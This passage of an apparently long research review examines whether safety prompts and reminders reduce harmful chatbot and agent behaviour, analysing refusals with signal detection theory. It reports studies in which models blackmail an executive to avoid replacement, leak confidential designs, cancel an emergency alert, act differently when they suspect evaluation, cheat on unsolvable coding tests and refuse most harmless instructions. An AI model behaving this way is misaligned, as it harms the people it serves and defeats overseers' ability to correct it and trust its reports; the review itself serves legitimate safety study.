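That conclusion is too strong for so few cases. If 20 of the 22 participants were in the advice conditions and the fuller prompt halved the risk, we would expect about 13 under the minimal prompt and 7 under the fuller one. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four even if the prompts were equally safe. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether safety text makes GPT-4o's advice safer, though it is good evidence that the model rarely gives ordinary users harmful advice in a single conversation, at least of the kind that the screening model could catch.

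GPT-4o made slightly fewer suggestions relative to the length of the conversation under the fuller prompt than under the minimal one. The change made no detectable difference to whether participants later followed its advice. About three quarters of those in the advice conditions said they had followed it.

Lalwani and Salam (2026), in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, tested similar conversations with much riskier requests. They had a model write 80 messages about stress, body image, loneliness and substance use, from invented users who described an unhealthy habit and wanted approval or help with it. Six models answered every message under each of three system prompts, producing 1,440 replies.

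The first of the three prompts was empty, the second asked for a supportive and friendly companion, and the third told the model to "strongly validate the user's feelings" in very warm language. None was a safety prompt. GPT-4o graded the replies from 0 to 2 on several scales, four of which concerned safety: avoiding encouragement of harm, recognising risk, suggesting other help and keeping appropriate limits.

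The friendly prompt did not significantly change safety. The validating prompt lowered the average of the four safety scores from 1.44 to 1.04. On the scale for encouraging harm, the average fell from 1.44 to 1.06, and the spread of the scores suggests that most replies were either good or bad. If so, nearly one reply in five went from good to bad. When one user wanted encouragement to extend a streak of days without speaking to anyone, several models praised the isolation as independence or strength. Some replies gave a brief warning and then helped with the harmful plan.

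Safety fell sharply in Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat-V3 and Qwen3-Next-80B. It stayed high in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2, which mostly declined to endorse the harmful goals under every prompt. Lalwani and Salam attribute the difference to each model's training and safeguards, but their experiment can't separate these from other differences between the models. They also graded a sample of 144 replies themselves without knowing which model or prompt had produced them, and GPT-4o's grades agreed reasonably well with theirs.

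The rest of the system prompt therefore also matters to a developer considering a reminder. An instruction about tone that didn't mention safety reduced safety in four of these models by more than Self-Reminder improved it in most of the small models above. Lalwani and Salam recommend strong validation only in prompts that also draw attention to risks and limits. They did not test such a prompt, so it is unclear how much of the lost safety a reminder would recover.

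### The results side by side

The table gives harmful-compliance rates, except in the last two rows. The *PsychoSafe* figures are 100% minus its refusal rates. The row for the trial of advice counts participants. The last row gives an average safety score out of 2, where a lower score means less safe replies. The added text in that row is the validating prompt, not a safety prompt.

| Study | Model | Kind of request | Baseline | With added text | Change |
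|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Jailbreak prompts | 67.2% | 19.3% | −47.9 points |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4, Llama-2 and Vicuna | Jailbreak prompts | 14.2% to 86.7% | 4.7% to 69.6% | −9.2 to −17.1 points |
| *When LLM Defenses Backfire* | Five small open models | Plain harmful requests | 20.0% on average | 20.8% on average | +0.7 points (−4.5 to +3.5) |
| *PsychoSafe* | One base model | Plain harmful requests | 41.0% | 21.5% | −19.5 points |
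| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | GPT-oss-20b | Harm the model must infer | 32% | 3% | −29 points |
| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | GPT-4.1 | Harm the model must infer | 80% | 24% | −56 points |
| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | GPT-5.2 | Harm the model must infer | 22% | 1% | −22 points |
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o | Ordinary requests for advice | 22 of 2,302 participants, all conditions together | Same total | No detectable difference between prompts |
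| Lalwani and Salam | Six models | Requests to approve of unhealthy habits | 1.44 out of 2 | 1.04 out of 2 | −0.40 |

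## Do reminders work when the model acts through tools?

Safety text can reduce harmful behaviour in models that use tools, but it didn't eliminate it in any of the main tests. Self-Reminder lowered the rate of harmful behaviour by an average of 5.5 percentage points across 17 models controlling a simulated hospital robot. Rules forbidding particular acts had a larger effect in one model, with falls of 21 and 59 points, but the model still committed those acts in more than a third of its runs.

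### Why acting differs from answering

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account, a database or the controls of a robot. The model writes a command, an application carries it out and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then writes another command or a final reply. The commands can do harm even if the final reply is harmless.

The harm often comes from a combination of ordinary steps. *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks an agent to send the latest experimental results to a collaborator at another company. The agent reads the data and sends the email. Both steps are routine, but the data is stored with a note that the results must not be shared externally. Self-Reminder warns against generating "harmful or misleading content" but doesn't tell the model to look for such a note.

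Refusing isn't always the safe response. If a user asks an agent to email John and the address book contains two Johns, the agent should ask which one. Zhang and colleagues found that on tasks an agent could complete safely, models with strong safety scores, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were about as helpful as models that were much less safe. The safer models scored well because they did the tasks properly as well as because they refused more.

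*Agent-SafetyBench* contains 2,000 test cases, most of them in simulated environments with tools. The 16 models tested behaved safely in an average of 68.4% of the text-only cases but only 30.4% of the cases with tools, and every model did worse with tools. The gap doesn't measure the effect of tools alone, because the two groups contain different tasks and the cases with tools cover carelessness as well as misuse. But the text-only cases weren't obviously easier, since only they used jailbreak prompts.

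Models may also have had less safety training for this kind of work. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools. It later added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to that training, which substantially reduced harmful behaviour by agents, even though the tools were no use for the training requests. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by The Decoder, some kinds of misuse appeared when the model operated a computer but were absent or much rarer in text. A reminder that relies on a model's usual standards will do little if the model doesn't apply those standards to its actions.

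An agent's safety text also competes with text about its task. The system prompt usually describes the agent's job and tools, and the results of each command add more. Length alone doesn't necessarily make safety training fail, but *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* found that models are much less safe when they have to combine scattered pieces of information, as agents often must.

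### Self-Reminder in a hospital robot

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Mahiro Nakao and Kazuhiro Takemoto tested 72 models as controllers of a robot in a simulated patient room. Each model received a description of the robot's role, its 11 skills, and the people and equipment in the room. It then received one instruction, which it could refuse or turn into commands. A mock server replied to each command as though the robot had carried it out.

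The 270 harmful instructions cover nine categories of misconduct, with 30 instructions for each. Examples include ignoring an emergency alarm, giving a patient someone else's medication and displaying health records on the room's television. GPT-4.1 wrote the instructions for six categories but refused to write them for the other three, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini for those. GPT-5.4 judged the responses against the American Medical Association's ethical principles and counted a response as a violation if it broke at least one.

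Without a reminder, the models' violation rates averaged 54.4% and ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Most model families refused requests for theft and destruction more often than requests to delay emergency help or change a medical device's settings. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that the models recognise overt destruction more easily, while a request to change a device's settings can look like a legitimate clinical order.

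The researchers then added Self-Reminder to the 17 models with violation rates above 80%. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, or about 15 fewer violations per model out of 270. Fifteen of the 17 models improved, and if the reminder had no effect, a difference this consistent would occur about one time in a thousand (p = 0.001). The largest drop was 13.0 points, in Llama3-Med42-8B, a model that other developers had trained further on medical text. With the reminder, violation rates still ranged from 71.9% to 97.4%, far too high for a robot that looks after patients.

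One of the 17 models was a later version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in Xie and colleagues' experiment. It started at 93.3%. The three largest improvements were in other models, so it improved by at most 11.5 points, compared with almost 48 points for the version Xie and colleagues tested. This suggests that a large effect on jailbreak prompts in a chat doesn't carry over to plain instructions to a robot.

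It doesn't show that the tools weakened the reminder, however. Self-Reminder also made almost no difference on average when small models received plain harmful requests in a chat, so the kind of request could be the main reason. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same models the same harmful requests with and without tools.

### What the robot test shows about safer models

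Nakao and Takemoto tested the reminder only on the worst models, so their result is weak evidence about the other 55. The Claude models, for example, had an average violation rate of only 13.5%, so a reminder could prevent few violations. But if a reminder depends on safety training the model already has, as Nakao and Takemoto argue, it might prevent a larger share of those violations than it did in the worst models. GPT-4's results in Xie and colleagues' chat experiment fit that pattern, but the robot study did not test it.

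If a safer model already refuses many harmless requests, a small gain in safety might also not justify a reminder that made it refuse even more of them. The researchers rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one of similar length and structure. Without a reminder, the 72 models refused an average of 11.9% of these harmless instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

Among the 17 models that received the reminder, refusals of harmless instructions rose in nine, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. The overall change wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.569). But medgemma-4b-it, a small medical model from Google, refused 19 of 270 harmless instructions (7.0%) without the reminder and 260 (96.3%) with it. The significance test ranks the changes by size, so this 89-point increase counts for little more than the next largest change. A hospital that relied on the overall result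 could end up with a robot that refused almost every legitimate instruction.

With the reminder, medgemma-4b-it refused nearly all harmless instructions but still committed violations on most harmful ones, as every model's violation rate stayed at or above 71.9%. The researchers don't comment on this odd combination. Inaction can count as a violation, such as when the instruction is to ignore an alarm, but that seems unlikely to explain a rate above 70% across nine categories. Someone would have to read the model's responses to find out what went wrong.

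The scoring of the robot test also needs more checking. The researchers checked the automatic harmfulness scores by hand for only 45 responses. Models from the GPT family wrote, validated and judged most of the material, and the researchers acknowledge that those models could share biases.

### A list of mistakes to avoid

Zhang and colleagues tried safety prompts that were much more specific than Self-Reminder. They had identified ten ways agents go wrong, such as using a tool despite a known problem with it, or trusting a tool's result without checking it. One prompt listed all ten and told the model to avoid them. A longer version described each mistake in more detail and gave examples.

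Neither defence prompt made Qwen2.5-7B safer, while GPT-4o improved somewhat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved safely in 59.4% of cases without a defence prompt and in less than 70% even with the longer one. This gain of less than 11 points left about three quarters or more of its unsafe results in place.

This result is disappointing, given that the people who wrote the prompts had also designed the test and knew exactly which mistakes it contained. A model can be given a rule against trusting unchecked results and still fail to identify one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker models benefit less from such prompts and recommend further training instead. They tested models from 2024, though, and newer ones may well follow a long list of rules better.

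Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to score safety, and it agreed with human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200 interactions, compared with 75.5% for GPT-4o on the same kind of sample. Judging an agent is harder than judging a chat reply because the judge has to follow the whole sequence of commands and results. When they discuss the defence prompts, Zhang and colleagues cover only safety, so their discussion doesn't show whether the prompts also stopped agents from completing legitimate tasks.

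### Prohibitions against blackmail and leaks

Safety text had a much larger effect in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of whether models would harm the company they worked for. Each model played an email agent at a fictional company and could send messages without human approval. In the main version, the system prompt told the agent to serve American interests. The agent then learned from the emails that the company was changing direction and would replace it that day with a model that had the opposite goal.

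In the blackmail scenario, the agent also learned that the executive behind the replacement was having an affair. In the espionage scenario, a supposed competitor asked for a military contractor's confidential designs. The researchers wrote both scenarios so that the harmful act seemed to be the only way to protect the agent's goal. They also revised the prompts repeatedly to make Claude Opus 4 and an earlier Claude model misbehave, so the rates don't measure how often agents would misbehave in ordinary use.

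The researchers then added three rules to Claude Opus 4's system prompt, telling it not to endanger people, not to spread personal affairs or use them as leverage, and not to disclose confidential information outside the company. With 100 runs in each condition, blackmail fell from 96% to 37% and espionage from 96% to 75%. Allowing for sampling error alone, the drop was between about 49 and 69 percentage points for blackmail and between 12 and 30 for espionage.

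These rules forbade the exact acts that the scenarios tested for, yet Claude Opus 4 still leaked the designs three times out of four. The models' written reasoning suggests why forbidding an act may not be enough. In runs from the main experiments, Grok 3 Beta called blackmail unethical before choosing it, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote that national security justified breaking confidentiality. A rule adds little information when the model has already recognised the problem, so to work it has to outweigh the goal that the system prompt gives the model.

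Another experiment in the study raises doubts about how the rules reduced blackmail. The researchers added a notice that told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment, but didn't forbid anything. Claude Opus 4 said the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs and blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those. It said it was in an evaluation in 64.8% of the runs and blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of those. In the remaining runs, it didn't say which it was in.

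Even if the model had committed blackmail in every remaining run, its overall rate would have been about 30%. Without the notice, the rate was 86% or 96%, depending on whether the agent also had a conflicting goal. A notice with no safety rule therefore reduced blackmail by at least 56 percentage points, about as much as the three prohibitions did. A rule against using personal affairs as leverage might also make the scenario look like a test, in which case the rule would work less well in a real company. This is a guess, because Anthropic warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

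Anthropic has since made much more progress on these scenarios through training. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the evaluation, so the 96% figure is out of date for Claude. However, a later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes other failures in simulated deployments, such as agents altering records or hiding a code change.

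### Reminders in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read and edit a programmer's files. Anthropic tests how it responds to malicious requests, such as for malware, and whether it still completes legitimate tasks. In some of these tests, the application adds a reminder when the model reads a file, so the reminder appears near the potentially dangerous material.

*Claude Code*, an unofficial web summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these figures:

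| Model | File-reading reminder | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate and dual-use tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | 96.72% | 92.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 80.94% | 97.47% |

The two rows differ in both the model and the reminder, so we can't isolate the reminder's effect by comparing them. But the results show that a capable model can refuse nearly all of these requests without the reminder.

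Results also depend on the test. *Anthropic's new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*, a news article about Claude Opus 4.5, reports that the model refused all 150 malicious requests in one test of agentic coding but did worse in the Claude Code test. Anthropic says in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as comparable to or better than Opus 4.8 across its agent tests. These comparisons between models don't isolate the effect of a reminder either.

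A different coding test compares the same models with and without safety text. It gives the model programming problems that have no honest solution and measures how often the model cheats. With a prompt against cheating, the rate fell from 37.5% to 20.0% in Mythos Preview, from 45.0% to 37.5% in Opus 4.6 and from 40.0% to 27.5% in Sonnet 4.6. The average drop was 12.5 points, but every model still cheated on at least a fifth of the problems. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, so the test may have had only 40 problems. If so, chance could account for much of the difference between the models' improvements.

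### Do specific rules near the risky step work better?

The largest falls came from specific rules, but the studies also differ in their models, tasks and starting rates.

| Safety text | Models | Change in harmful or unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| General appeal to responsibility | 17 robot controllers | −5.5 points on average |
| List of ten mistakes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Less than 11 points of improvement |
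| Prompt against cheating | Three Claude models | −7.5 to −17.5 points |
| Rules against specific acts | Claude Opus 4 | −59 points (blackmail), −21 points (espionage) |

A specific rule is likely to help when it gives information the model lacks, such as that certain results are confidential. The list of ten mistakes was also specific but had little effect. It described general types of error, which the model still had to recognise in each new situation, whereas the rules in the blackmail study named the act itself.

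General wording can also be effective if it changes the agent's goal. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with eight different goals in the espionage scenario, this time without a threat to replace it. The model leaked the designs in 57% of runs when its goal was to serve American interests, but in only 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. Under the explicit prohibitions, the rate was still 75%, but the comparison is unfair to them because they had to work against a competing goal, which the ethical goal replaced. The responsible-sounding goal of safe and responsible AI was less effective, with leaks in 26% of runs, compared with 20% for the goal of rapid deployment.

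There is even less evidence on where to place a reminder. Half of the reminder in the robot test came immediately after the instruction, right before the model had to act, and the effect was still small. Anthropic also ran a deliberately unrealistic scenario in which an agent could cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die. Alongside its description of this power, the prompt told the agent to cancel an alert only if it was certain that the alarm was false. Claude Opus 4 cancelled the alert in 65% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 94%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never did. So a specific rule beside the tool doesn't reliably prevent misuse. The rule may have prevented some cases, but the scenario had no version without it for comparison.

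An experiment could separate the effects of wording and placement by testing a general reminder and a specific rule in the same agent, each both in the system prompt and beside the tool. It would also need legitimate tasks that use the same tool, because a rule that stopped the agent from cancelling any alert would prevent legitimate cancellations, such as those during a fire drill. Anthropic recommends that a person approve each irreversible action, which doesn't depend on the agent following a rule.

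## Do reminders improve a model's judgement or only make it refuse more?

Most safety prompts make a model more likely to refuse any request, harmful or harmless, without making it much better at telling the two apart. Gupta and Tanwisuth found this pattern across 13 models and 72 system prompts. In a few other tests, a prompt did seem to make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Whether it is worth using a prompt that only makes a model refuse more depends on how many of a product's requests are harmful and how bad the harm would be.

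### How signal detection theory separates the two effects

A radiologist who finds more tumours than a colleague may be more skilled, or may just report every faint shadow. To find out which, a hospital would also count how often each of them reports a tumour in a healthy patient. Signal detection theory turns these counts into two numbers, one for skill and one for readiness to report a tumour. The same method works for refusals, with harmful requests in place of tumours. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

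The theory assumes that every request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful requests usually give more than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The standard version assumes that each group follows a bell curve and that the curves are equally wide. The model refuses whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Discriminability (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and the response criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

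d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the model refuses harmful and harmless requests at the same rate. A c of 0 means the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse equals the share of harmless requests it refuses. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

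Suppose a reminder changes a model's refusals as follows:

| | Harmful refused (H) | Harmless refused (FA) | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reminder | 90% | 10% | 1.28 | −1.28 | 2.56 | 0 |
| With reminder | 95% | 18% | 1.64 | −0.92 | 2.56 | −0.36 |

The reminder halves the number of harmful requests that the model fulfils but does not change d′, so the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests no better than before. A lower threshold for refusing is enough to explain the whole effect. Out of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the model now makes 23 mistakes instead of 20. If the reminder had raised hits to 95% and left false alarms at 10%, d′ would have risen to 2.93.

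These numbers describe what a model does, so a model with a low d′ may recognise harmful requests and fulfil them anyway.

### Gupta and Tanwisuth's comparison of 72 prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote eight families of system prompts, each with a different priority, such as answering, refusing, asking about unclear intentions or offering safe partial help. They wrote each family at three levels of precision, with three wordings per level, for a total of 72 prompts. They used 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from XSTest and HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to calculate d′ and c. They also used 2,520 items from IHEval, a test of conflicting instructions, to study other kinds of reply.

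They then estimated how much of the variation in each measure came from the model, the prompt's priority and the precision of its wording:

| Source of variation | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt's priority | .080 | .286 |
| Precision of wording | .014 (not significant) | .188 |

Partial η² is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains. The figure of .286 means that the prompt's priority accounts for 28.6% of the variation in c that remains after excluding differences due to the model and the precision of the wording. For d′, it accounts for only 8%. The values in a column can add up to more than 1 because each has a different denominator. Developers also can't use them to work out how many more requests a model will refuse.

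The criterion itself is more useful for that. It averaged .553 under the answer-first prompts and .302 under the refuse-first prompts, and all 13 models were more willing to refuse under the latter. More precise wording lowered the criterion from .506 to .435 and then to .363, while d′ stayed almost level at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. A model with a d′ of 2.37 would refuse about 75% of harmful requests and 4.5% of harmless ones under the vague wording, and about 79% and 6.1% under the most precise wording.

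Across all three test sets, the models refused 20.8% of requests under the refuse-first prompts and 15.5% under the other seven prompt families. Both figures come from runs with a system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth also ran the models without one, but they left those results out of the statistical comparison because a missing prompt has no level of precision. Their main findings are therefore about replacing one prompt with another, and adding a reminder to an empty system prompt might have a different effect.

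The effect of precision is also hard to isolate. The vague answer-first prompts only ask for helpful, direct answers, while the most precise ones also tell the model how to handle requests it shouldn't answer, for example by refusing them. Several other prompt families change in the same way. The models may have refused more because the longer prompts mentioned refusal rather than because they were clearer. But those prompts also told the models to answer safe requests, and d′ still hardly changed.

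The analysis also assumes that a given prompt shifts every model by the same amount. If a prompt made one model better at separating requests and another worse, the two changes would cancel out in the average and count as unexplained variation. Gupta and Tanwisuth report that the direction of the differences in d′ between prompts did vary from model to model. A small average effect on d′ therefore doesn't rule out a large effect on a particular model.

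### Limits of the refusal counts

Because of the cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated d′ and c for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from only 28 to 30 requests each. All 13 models had 28 requests in common, and just eight of those were harmful. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the three frontier models, the prompt's priority still explained far more of the variation in c (.360) than in d′ (.063). The same was true on the 28 shared requests (.215 and .060). The general pattern is therefore fairly secure, but the study provides little evidence about how a prompt affects any one of the frontier models.

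The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that saw only the replies. It agreed with the human rater on 68.6% of replies overall, but agreement varied widely by type of reply. It matched the rater on 18 of the 21 replies the rater called refusals, but on only five of the 27 the rater called safe help, labelling 15 of those as compliance and six as refusal. All the replies in this check came from the three frontier models, so the check doesn't validate the labels for the ten models that supplied most of the data.

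The d′ calculation also treats all replies other than refusals the same way. If a user asks for help with a crime and the model asks what the user intends, or offers a safe alternative, the reply counts as a miss, just as detailed instructions would. Clarifying questions made up 47.4% of all replies under the clarify-first prompts and 32.3% under the others. The clarify-first prompts had a significantly lower d′ than the answer-first prompts (2.28 against 2.46), but some of that gap could come from the scoring. A prompt that replaced refusals with safe help would score worse on this measure, although many users would prefer it.

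### Llama-2 and Mistral in 2023

In *XSTest*, an early comparison of models with and without safety prompts, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) labelled all the replies by hand. They tested the largest Llama-2 chat model with its original default prompt, which asked it to be helpful but to avoid "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". They also tested a small model from Mistral, with and without the "guardrail" prompt that the company recommended.

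The system prompt barely improved Llama-2's refusal of unsafe requests. Without it, the model fully refused 195 of 200 unsafe requests and partially refused the other five. With it, the model fully refused 199. But full refusals of safe requests rose from 35 to 95 out of 250. Asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama-2 listed supermarkets and vending machines without the prompt, but warned about illegal drugs with it. Llama-2's developers removed the prompt after an earlier version of the paper and other critics drew attention to such refusals.

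Mistral's model had the opposite problem. Without a safety prompt, it fully answered 128 of the 200 unsafe requests. The guardrail prompt cut that to seven but raised outright refusals of safe requests from two to 24, a trade most developers would readily accept. The model's d′ rose from 1.7 to 2.5.

However, the rise in d′ may not mean that the model got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, because the calculation assumes that the evidence of harm follows equally wide bell curves for both. If that evidence varied about 1.7 times as much among safe requests as among unsafe ones, lowering the threshold for refusal alone would produce the same refusal rates. The replies were also inconsistent. With the guardrail prompt, the model refused to justify discrimination against non-binary and Romani people but justified it against trans and disabled people.

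Röttger and colleagues think that models react too strongly to particular words, such as "kill", and that safety prompts can make this worse. Llama-2 did particularly badly on questions about violence in games, sport and other safe contexts, refusing 60% outright without the prompt and 96% with it. GPT-4, with a system prompt that only called it a helpful assistant, refused nearly as many unsafe requests as Llama-2 and only 6.4% of the safe ones. Its d′ was about 3.5, higher than Llama-2's with or without the safety prompt, so using a better model improved discrimination more than adding the prompt did.

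### Newer models and prompts that seem to improve discrimination

Two later studies report refusal rates that allow the same calculation. The table compares them with the 2023 results, and each arrow points from the result without the safety prompt to the result with it.

| Model and study | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B (Röttger and colleagues) | 97.5% → 99.5% | 14.0% → 38.0% | 3.0 → 2.9 | −0.4 → −1.1 |
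| Mistral-7B (Röttger and colleagues) | 23.5% → 87.5% | 0.8% → 9.6% | 1.7 → 2.5 | 1.6 → 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (*PsychoSafe*) | 59.0% → 78.5% | 13.2% → 24.0% | 1.3 → 1.5 | 0.4 → 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (inferred harm) | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% | 1.0 → 2.8 | 1.3 → 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (inferred harm) | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% | 2.8 → 3.4 | 0.6 → −0.6 |
| GPT-oss-20b (inferred harm) | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% | 2.1 → 3.1 | 0.6 → −0.3 |

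The prompt in *PsychoSafe* mostly made Qwen more likely to refuse. The 0.15 rise in d′ could easily be chance in a test of this size, but the change in c is much too large to be chance. Qwen refused more of the safe requests even though the prompt included instructions to use context to distinguish intentions and to treat educational questions as non-sensitive.

The last three rows come from *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, which prompted models to consider the harm of information they had pieced together from a long text. All three models improved on d′. The evidence of a real improvement is strongest for GPT-4.1, which refused far more harmful requests and slightly fewer harmless ones. A lower threshold for refusing can't explain that, because it would have increased both kinds of refusal.

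The values for these three models are rough. The table counts a reply as a refusal whenever the study scored it as safe, even if it was partly harmful. The harmful and harmless requests also came from separate sets, so they differ in more than harmfulness. But the size of GPT-4.1's improvement suggests that a prompt can help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones when it tells the model to make a check it usually skips.

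### Self-Reminder and needless refusals

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* tested Self-Reminder on safe and unsafe XSTest requests, which gives these values of d′ and c, and on everyday questions:

| Model | Everyday questions refused outright | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1.6% → 2.0% | 2.4 → 2.1 | 0.3 → 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% → 2.8% | 3.1 → 3.1 | 0.1 → −0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.0% → 0.4% | 3.2 → 3.0 | 1.0 → 0.9 |
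| Phi-3.5-mini | 2.8% → 2.4% | 2.9 → 2.3 | 1.0 → 0.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.6% → 1.6% | 2.4 → 2.9 | 0.2 → 0.5 |
| Average | 1.9% → 1.8% | 2.8 → 2.7 | 0.5 → 0.4 |

None of the changes in d′ is large enough to rule out chance. As in the worked example, Llama became more ready to refuse while its d′ stayed level. Qwen became less ready to refuse, the opposite of what a developer would expect from a safety reminder. Averages can also hide the worst cases, such as medgemma-4b-it, which refused almost every harmless robot instruction.

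Self-Defend, which makes the model check each request first, stopped far more harmful replies but did not improve judgement, as average d′ fell from 2.8 to 2.3. If partial refusals of harmless requests also count as false alarms, average d′ is between 2.2 and 2.3 both with and without Self-Defend. Either way, models gave fewer harmful replies because they refused much more readily. With Self-Defend, Mistral refused 67.7% of everyday questions outright and Qwen refused 36.6%.

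Self-Reminder increases unnecessary refusals much less, and mostly for requests that sound risky. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested it on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it one word at a time. Refusals of safe XSTest requests rose by 8.3 percentage points, from 12.2% to about 20.6%. The models refused less than 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks on average.

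Specific rules may cause few refusals of legitimate requests. *SkillShield* (2026) tested security instructions for coding agents on 731 legitimate programming tasks. Rules written in advance, which usually name particular command patterns, led six models to refuse an average of 0.11% to 0.14% of the tasks. Broader principles drawn from past failures caused more refusals, averaging 1.49% in the worst set-up, because legitimate tasks can show the same warning signs. The test counted only refusals on safety grounds, so it doesn't show whether the agents completed the tasks as well as before.

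### When a shift towards refusal is worth its cost

In the worked example, the reminder adds five refusals per 100 harmful requests and eight per 100 harmless ones. Suppose a product receives 10,000 risky-sounding requests, of which 100 are harmful. The reminder prevents five harmful replies and causes 792 needless refusals, about 158 for each harmful reply it prevents. If half the requests were harmful, it would prevent 250 harmful replies and cause 400 needless refusals, 1.6 for each harmful reply prevented.

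The same calculation for the prompts above gives the number of extra harmless requests refused for each extra harmful one:

| Prompt | 50% of requests harmful | 10% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B's guardrail prompt | 0.14 | 1.2 | 14 |
| *PsychoSafe*'s prompt on Qwen3.5-27B | 0.55 | 5 | 55 |
| Worked example | 1.6 | 14 | 158 |
| Llama-2-70B's default prompt | 12 | 108 | 1,188 |

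A prompt is worth adding if one harmful reply is worse than that number of needless refusals. Mistral's guardrail prompt easily meets this test when a tenth of the requests are harmful. Llama-2's default prompt looks bad in every column, and its real benefit is smaller than the table shows, because the harmful replies it "prevented" were already partial refusals without it.

Whether the extra refusals are worthwhile also depends on the harm. A criminal can easily get a phishing email elsewhere, so refusing 158 users to stop one criminal may not be justified. Refusing that many would be well worth it to prevent serious help with a biological weapon. Röttger and colleagues think many applications can reasonably tolerate some needless refusals for a significant gain in safety, since a refusal limits a model's usefulness but doesn't obviously cause harm.

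Needless refusals can do damage in some fields, though. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, in which models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. Stating that the work was authorised didn't remove the difference. The study did not test reminders, but a reminder that made these models refuse more could leave defenders without help during an attack.

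Signal detection theory also gives the best criterion for a product. If there are R harmless requests for every harmful one, and a harmful reply is K times as bad as a needless refusal, total cost is lowest when c = ln(R/K) / d′. Take the model in the worked example, with a d′ of 2.56, and let 1% of requests be harmful, so that R is 99:

| A harmful reply is worse than a needless refusal by a factor of | Best c | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
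|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 65% | 1.5% |
| 99 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | −0.90 | 99% | 35% |

If the factor is 10, the model already refuses too much without a reminder, and adding one makes this worse. If the factor is 1,000, the model should refuse more than a third of harmless requests, and it still refuses too little with the reminder. So whether the same shift helps depends on where the model starts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a study of whether models know when to act. They altered the models themselves to change how readily they acted, without significantly changing their discriminability. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too eager.

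All of these figures leave out ordinary requests, which far outnumber risky-sounding ones in most products. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, 1,900 are harmless but sound risky, and 98,000 are ordinary. At *PsychoSafe*'s rates, adding a prompt would prevent about 20 harmful replies and make the chatbot refuse about 205 more of the harmless requests that sound risky. If the prompt also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.2 percentage points, the chatbot would refuse another 196 requests, nearly doubling the number of extra refusals of harmless requests.

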